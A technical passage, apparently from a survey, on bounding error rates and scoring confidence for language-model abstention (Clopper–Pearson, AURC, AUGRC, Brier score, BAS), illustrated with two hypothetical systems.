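The choice of bound matters most when labels are scarce. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compares Clopper–Pearson with the simpler Hoeffding bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the sample's error rate, where δ is the permitted risk. With no errors, a 5% risk and a target of 95%, the Hoeffding bound needs 600 accepted answers, about ten times as many as Clopper–Pearson.

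One study tested seven language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on trivia questions, measuring uncertainty by how much the meaning of ten sampled answers varied. With an allowed error rate of 5%, the Hoeffding bound gave no threshold for six of the models in any of 100 random splits of the data. The Clopper–Pearson bound gave one in every split for four models, and those thresholds accepted 57% to 72% of the models' answers.

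Dong and Shinnou's guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Their proof divides the permitted risk among the thresholds, but their algorithm uses the full risk for each one. The algorithm also continues after a threshold fails, so it lacks the protection of Learn then Test's fixed order.

Their results also show why relying on a threshold that only just qualifies is risky. For Vicuna-13B on commonsense questions, Clopper–Pearson yielded a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%, above the 5% limit. When few samples yield a qualifying threshold, those that do are mainly lucky ones, so checking the threshold on fresh answers is especially useful.

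*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a different bound for a system in which Jev judges first and GPT-6 takes the uncertain cases. The bound is the mean accuracy difference minus 1.645 × SD / √k, where SD is the standard deviation of the difference per item and k is the number of labelled pairs. A threshold passes if the bound is at least −2 percentage points. The bound can mislead in small samples because, if the difference is zero for every pair, it is zero whether there are ten pairs or 1,000. Clopper–Pearson does not have this problem, since ten correct answers out of ten give a lower bound of only 74%.

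### A prompt instead of a threshold

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, let the model decide whether to answer. In the prompt, they request a confidence score, list principles such as telling the truth, and state the scoring: one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know". With this scoring, answering earns more on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%.

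If GPT-5 mini had followed the rules with accurate probabilities, at most 30% of its answers would have been wrong. It answered 56% of the questions about obscure facts, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. That is much better than the 53.3% error rate without the prompt, but the method can't guarantee a particular error rate.

Zong and colleagues abbreviate the error rate among answered questions as FAR, for "false-answer rate". Readers could easily mistake this for the false acceptance rate, which is the share of questions the model would get wrong that it answers instead of declining. In another test, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and later asked for its best guess on the questions it had declined. The FAR was 22%, meaning that 22% of the answers it initially gave were wrong. The false acceptance rate was only 12%, because the model had declined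 most of the questions it would have got wrong.

### Separate thresholds for wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no correct answer, for example because they rest on a false assumption. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence can identify such questions, using five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Confidence based on token probabilities separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, while a classifier using the model's internal state reached 0.97 to 0.99.

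Wagner therefore sets one threshold for confidence in the answer and another for whether the question is answerable. The system answers only if both scores are high enough. It is allowed to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions. For answerable questions, it is allowed to give at most 50% of the answers the model gets wrong. Wagner chooses the thresholds on one part of the data, checks both limits with Clopper–Pearson bounds on a second part, and measures coverage on a third.

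For Llama 3.1 8B, the two thresholds met both limits and accepted 12 of 16 correct answers. A single confidence threshold also met both limits but accepted only five. A combined score built from both signals accepted 13. The two thresholds and the combined score each met both limits for two of the five models. Separate thresholds let a company tighten one limit without changing the other.

The limit on wrong answers is very loose. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so if the system accepts 75% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, about 48% of the answers it accepts for these questions are wrong.

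The classifier's near-perfect results also depend on the test questions. The words in a question alone predicted, with an AUROC of 0.87, whether it was answerable. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false assumptions, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. For four of the five models, a threshold could still keep answers to questions with false assumptions at or below 15%, but the system then answered at most a quarter of the sound questions.

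Wagner could not set a stricter limit on wrong answers, partly because the second part of the data contained only 18 to 22 of them per model. With 20 wrong answers and none accepted, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the false acceptance rate is still 14%. To promise a false acceptance rate of at most 5%, a company needs at least 59 labelled wrong answers, all below the threshold. If its model is right 95% of the time, it has to label about 1,180 answers to find that many.

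## Which measures show high-confidence errors?

Systems A and B have the same accuracy and AUROC, but System B gives ten wrong answers with a confidence of 0.99, higher than its confidence in any correct answer. The table compares the two systems on other measures.

| Measure | System A | System B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate when at least 90% of correct answers are accepted | 0% | 10% | A |
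| False acceptance rate when at least 95% of correct answers are accepted | 100% | 10% | B |
| Error rate among answers at 0.9 or above | 0% | 1.1% | A |
| Coverage with at most 1% errors | 81% | 0% | A |
| Coverage with at most 2% errors | 81% | 91% | B |
| Partial AUROC, false acceptance rates up to 10% | 0.90 | 0 | A |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.015 | 0.060 | A |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.014 | Tie |
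| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.080 | 0.044 | B |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.17 | B |
| Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) | 0.743 | 0.790 | B |

Partial AUROC and AURC show the ten errors most clearly. Log loss and BAS both penalize very confident errors heavily, but they give System B the better score.

### Fixing one rate and reading off another

One option is to report the false acceptance rate at the highest threshold that accepts at least a chosen share of the correct answers, often 95%. System A does better when the share is 90%. To reach 95%, its threshold has to drop to 0.60, which lets in all its wrong answers. System B's false acceptance rate stays the same, so System B does better at 95%.

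Like AUROC, this measure depends only on the ranking, so it does not show how high the scores are.

Coverage at a fixed error rate is closer to what a company wants to know, which is how many answers it can accept if at most 1% of them may be wrong. System B cannot meet that target at any threshold, because its lowest error rate is 1.1%, with ten errors in 910 accepted answers. At a target of 2%, it covers more answers than System A. Reporting a single target would hide this jump in coverage, so it helps to report several, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does for software that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

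The threshold for accepting predictions should be set on separate data, using a confidence bound on the error rate. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for an image classifier with a 5% target and 1,000 labelled images. With a score based on the spread of the class probabilities, 84.8% of the test images were accepted, and the observed error rate among them was 2.05%. Adding a measure of how unusual each image was lowered coverage to 80.6%, with an observed error rate of 2.21%. Both rates were far below 5% because the bound leaves a margin, so readers need to know whether a reported rate is the target, the bound or the observed rate. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold for the second score kept the bound within the target, so coverage was zero and the error rate was undefined rather than 0%.

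Partial AUROC is the average height of the ROC curve over low false acceptance rates. For rates up to 10%, it is 0.90 for System A and 0 for System B, but extending the range to 20% raises System B's average to 0.50. The range should therefore match the false acceptance rates the company could tolerate. Narrow ranges also require many wrong answers, because if there are 100, a range up to 10% depends on only ten of them and a range up to 1% on only one. Like AUROC, partial AUROC depends only on the ranking.

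### The error rate above 0.9

The most direct measure is the share of wrong answers among those at or above a fixed cut-off. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* reports it for Jev on 6,020 multiple-choice questions from ten test sets, run in September 2026. Four of the sets were:

| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | Answers at 0.9 or above | Wrong among them | 95% interval |
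|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 85% | 0.855 | 848 of 1,273 | 3.9% | 3% to 5% |
| WMDP-Cyber (cybersecurity) | 63% | 0.774 | 550 of 1,987 | 7.5% | 6% to 10% |
| DbQA (biology databases) | 40% | 0.653 | 22 of 520 | 9.1% | 3% to 28% |
| LitQA2 (scientific papers) | 40% | 0.656 | 21 of 199 | 38.1% | 21% to 59% |

DbQA and LitQA2 have nearly the same accuracy and AUROC, but the error rate at confidence above 0.9 is four times as high on LitQA2. Some of this difference may be chance, since LitQA2 has only eight such errors and DbQA has two, and the intervals overlap. The difference between LitQA2 and WMDP-Bio is much too large to be chance.

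The false acceptance rate puts WMDP-Bio and LitQA2 in the opposite order. On WMDP-Bio, Jev gave about 188 wrong answers, 33 of them (18%) with confidence of 0.9 or above. On LitQA2, eight of its 119 wrong answers (7%) were that confident. Jev was rarely confident about the scientific papers, so the cut-off excluded most of its wrong answers there, but also nearly all of its correct ones. A report that gives only one of the two rates can make either test set look safer, depending on which rate it gives.

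Pooling the test sets would have hidden these differences. Jev's AUROC was 0.820 over all ten but as low as 0.62 on one. The pooled figure is inflated because confidence partly indicates which test set a question came from.

It also matters which number the cut-off applies to. Besides its probabilities, Jev returns a field called "confidence", which the audit found to be

(highest probability − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

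where n is the number of options. With four options, a probability of 0.90 appears as a confidence of 0.87. The audit applied its cut-off to the probability, so a company that sets 0.9 on the other field would accept fewer answers and should not expect the same error rates.

### AURC and its correction

AURC is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all coverage levels. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that it estimates the error rate to expect if someone picks the coverage at random. System B's accepted answers are all wrong at 1% coverage, and its error rate is still 10% at 10% coverage and 2% at 50%. System A's error rate stays at zero up to 81% coverage.

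An error near the top of the ranking therefore counts many times. If r is its position among N answers, starting from the most confident, it adds

(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N) / N

to the AURC. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place counts about 11 times as much as one in the middle.

AURC doesn't measure how high the confidence scores are. It also depends on accuracy, so a model with many errors has a high AURC even if it gives them all lower confidence than its correct predictions. *When should we trust the annotation?* corrects for accuracy by rescaling AURC so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. System A's rescaled AURC is 0.11 and System B's is 0.58.

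About three quarters of System B's AURC also comes from coverage levels between 1% and 91%. A company that uses a plain threshold can never operate at those levels, because System B's 900 correct answers all have the same confidence. Gogulapati's method computes AURC at those levels by averaging over random orders of the tied answers.

Luo and colleagues point out that a better AURC does not guarantee more coverage at the error rate a company needs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward based on AURC and compared it with two versions trained differently. On questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, the AURC-trained model's confidence gap was 0.37, compared with 0.02 and 0.06 for the other two. Yet when they required 75% accuracy on medical questions, it could answer only 3% of them.

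In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider the extra weight that AURC gives to high-confidence errors a flaw. In one of their comparisons, on small photographs, the method with better accuracy and AUROC had the worse AURC because of a few of its 446 errors, which were on ambiguous or wrongly labeled images.

Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all answers instead of by the accepted ones, and then averages over coverage. The weight of an error now falls in a straight line with its rank, so an error in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Traub and colleagues show that

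AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)²

where p is the accuracy. This is half the probability that, of two randomly drawn answers, both are wrong or the only wrong one has the higher confidence. For both systems it is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.014.

AUGRC is a sensible way to combine accuracy and AUROC, but it adds no information beyond those two numbers. The weighting that Traub and colleagues object to is useful for finding high-confidence errors, provided someone checks whether the top-ranked errors are real. Small differences in either measure can also come from how the area is calculated. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) notes that choosing between two common ways of adding up the area under the AUGRC curve can change which model scores better.

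Average precision is another common suggestion when errors are rare. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) uses it because AUROC can look too optimistic in that case. Average precision starts from the least confident answers and measures how many of them are wrong. System B gets 0.91 and System A 0.53, because most of System B's errors are among its least confident answers. A high average precision therefore means that most errors are easy to catch, but it gives little information about the errors made at 0.99 confidence.

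### Brier score and log loss

Both of these measures use the confidence values themselves and reward calibrated scores. For a wrong answer with confidence s, the Brier score adds s² and the log loss adds −ln(1 − s):

| Confidence of a wrong answer | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 9.21 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes an error at 0.99 confidence from one at 0.9999. Log loss does distinguish them, but ten errors at 0.99 add less to it (46 points in total) than System A's 100 errors at 0.80 (161 points). Log loss can also be high for a harmless reason, since a correct answer at 0.01 adds as much to it as a wrong one at 0.99.

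ECE is worse at showing high-confidence errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with a confidence of 0.99999, and one is wrong. ECE is below 0.001, although a calibrated model would make such an error only once in 100,000 answers on average. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes the calibrated size ratio, which adds 1/(1 − s) for each wrong answer, where s is the confidence in that answer, and divides the sum by the total number of answers. The ratio is about 1 for a calibrated score. In this example it is 100, meaning that a calibrated model would have to give 100 times as many answers before we would expect one such error.

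System A's ratio is 0.5 and System B's is 1.2, so this measure does flag System B. The evidence is weak, because System B's ratio is only 1.7 standard errors above 1, given a standard error of 0.135 from Martin-Maroto and colleagues' formula.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

BAS was designed for decisions about whether to accept an answer. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) start from a user with a threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. That penalty is one point at t = 0.5, nine at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Answering has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

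The system accepts an answer with confidence s at every threshold up to s. BAS averages the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1, each with equal weight. A correct answer earns one point at each threshold up to s, so its average is s. For a wrong answer, t/(1 − t) equals 1/(1 − t) − 1, and integrating the loss from 0 to s gives

score of a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s)

This is −0.19 at a confidence of 0.50, −0.81 at 0.80, and −3.62 at 0.99. A model's BAS is the mean over all its answers.

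If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected score at confidence s is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The derivative with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero when s = p. A model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Unlike log loss, BAS does not heavily penalize underconfidence. A correct answer given at confidence 0.01 scores just above zero.

Wu and colleagues asked 12 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, to state their confidence on three benchmarks. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, every model had a positive BAS, from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, all 12 scores were negative, from −0.48 to −3.86, so never answering would have scored better. On AIME, a mathematics competition, scores ranged from −6.52 to 0.57.

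The clearest case for BAS is a pair of models on SimpleQA:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| ECE | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| AURC | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BAS | −2.97 | −1.26 |

The first three measures are nearly equal. BAS differs because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. If the confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.95 to 0.9999, ECE hardly changes, but the BAS for that answer falls from −2.05 to −8.21.

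### Why BAS prefers System B

System A gains 810 × 0.95 + 90 × 0.60 = 823.5 points from its correct answers and loses 80.9 on its wrong ones, for an average of 0.743 points per answer. System B gains 855 points from its correct answers, then loses 36.2 on its ten errors at 0.99 confidence and 28.5 on its other 90 errors, for an average of 0.790.

System B's lead comes almost entirely from thresholds between 0.60 and 0.80, which add 0.062 to it. In this range, System A accepts all 100 of its errors, while System B accepts only 10. Above 0.95, System B accepts only errors and loses 0.016. At a threshold of 0.9, the two systems tie at 810 points.

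A company that will never use a threshold of 0.7 can give more weight to strict ones. Wu and colleagues suggest weights of 2t and 3t², and call the second "safety-critical". Applied to the two systems, different weights give:

| Weight on threshold t | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.743 | 0.790 |
| 2t | 0.666 | 0.725 |
| 3t² | 0.618 | 0.670 |
| 6t⁵ | 0.535 | 0.524 |
| Equal from 0.9 to 1, none below | 0.405 | 0.229 |

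Even the "safety-critical" weight favors System B, because half of that weight is on thresholds below 0.8. The order reverses only if the weight is much steeper or excludes low thresholds. The last row is the easiest to justify to others, because the company only has to name the range of thresholds it might use.

### One wrong answer at exactly 1

An answer with a confidence of 1 passes every threshold t. As t approaches 1, the penalty for an error grows without limit, and so does its average over the thresholds. A single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 therefore makes the BAS minus infinity. Log loss and the calibrated size ratio have the same problem.

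Wu and colleagues avoid this by lowering any confidence above 0.9999 to 0.9999, so one error subtracts at most 8.21 points. With a cap of 0.99, the maximum would be 3.62. The choice of cap matters a great deal for scores that often reach 1, such as Jev's rounded probabilities or agreement among a few samples.

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, give an extreme example. They estimated whether AI agents had completed office tasks, using the model Qwen-3.8 27B to judge the agents' work:

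| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.60 | −0.57 |
| Share of ten yes-or-no verdicts that were "yes" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 | −13.72 |

The second score is slightly better on the first three measures but far worse on BAS, probably because it gives a confidence of exactly 1 when all ten verdicts match. Its BAS of −13.72 is lower than any score possible under Wu and colleagues' cap, so King and colleagues must have allowed values closer to 1. BAS figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable, and the size of the difference in this table depends largely on the cap.

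A good BAS also does not show that a model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. If a model gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy p, its BAS is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). In King and colleagues' software-engineering test, agents succeeded 73.3% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.733 would score 0.38. The best method in the test scored 0.37, and another scored 0.36 even though its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

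Wu and colleagues found that recalibrating Llama 3.3 on SimpleQA raised its BAS from −2.97 to 0.02, about the same as the baseline of giving every answer a confidence of 0.194. Recalibration removed the harmful overconfidence but left confidence scores that were almost useless for selecting answers. Systems A and B both score above their constant-confidence baseline of 0.67.

### What to report

No single number in this section is enough, but these measures are enough together: the confidence histograms for correct and wrong answers, the number of answers in each, the confidence gap, AUROC, and the accepted errors and coverage at the threshold the company intends to use. Systems A and B have few distinct scores, so their histograms fit into a table. The threshold is 0.9, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

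| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of correct answers | 810 at 0.95, 90 at 0.60 | 900 at 0.95 |
| Confidence of wrong answers | 100 at 0.80 | 10 at 0.99, 90 at 0.60 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 900 and 100 | 900 and 100 |
| Confidence gap | 0.115 (0.108 to 0.122) | 0.311 (0.288 to 0.334) |
| AUROC | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) |
| Coverage | 81% (78% to 83%) | 91% (89% to 93%) |
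| Accepted errors | 0 | 10 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 0% (0% to 0.5%) | 1.1% (0.5% to 2.0%) |
| False acceptance rate | 0% (0% to 3.6%) | 10% (4.9% to 17.6%) |

The intervals for the gap and AUROC use standard errors, and the others are Clopper–Pearson intervals. System B's AUROC is three times as uncertain as System A's because it depends on how many of only 100 wrong answers are ranked at the top by confidence. If a new sample contained five such errors instead of ten, System B's AUROC would be 0.95.
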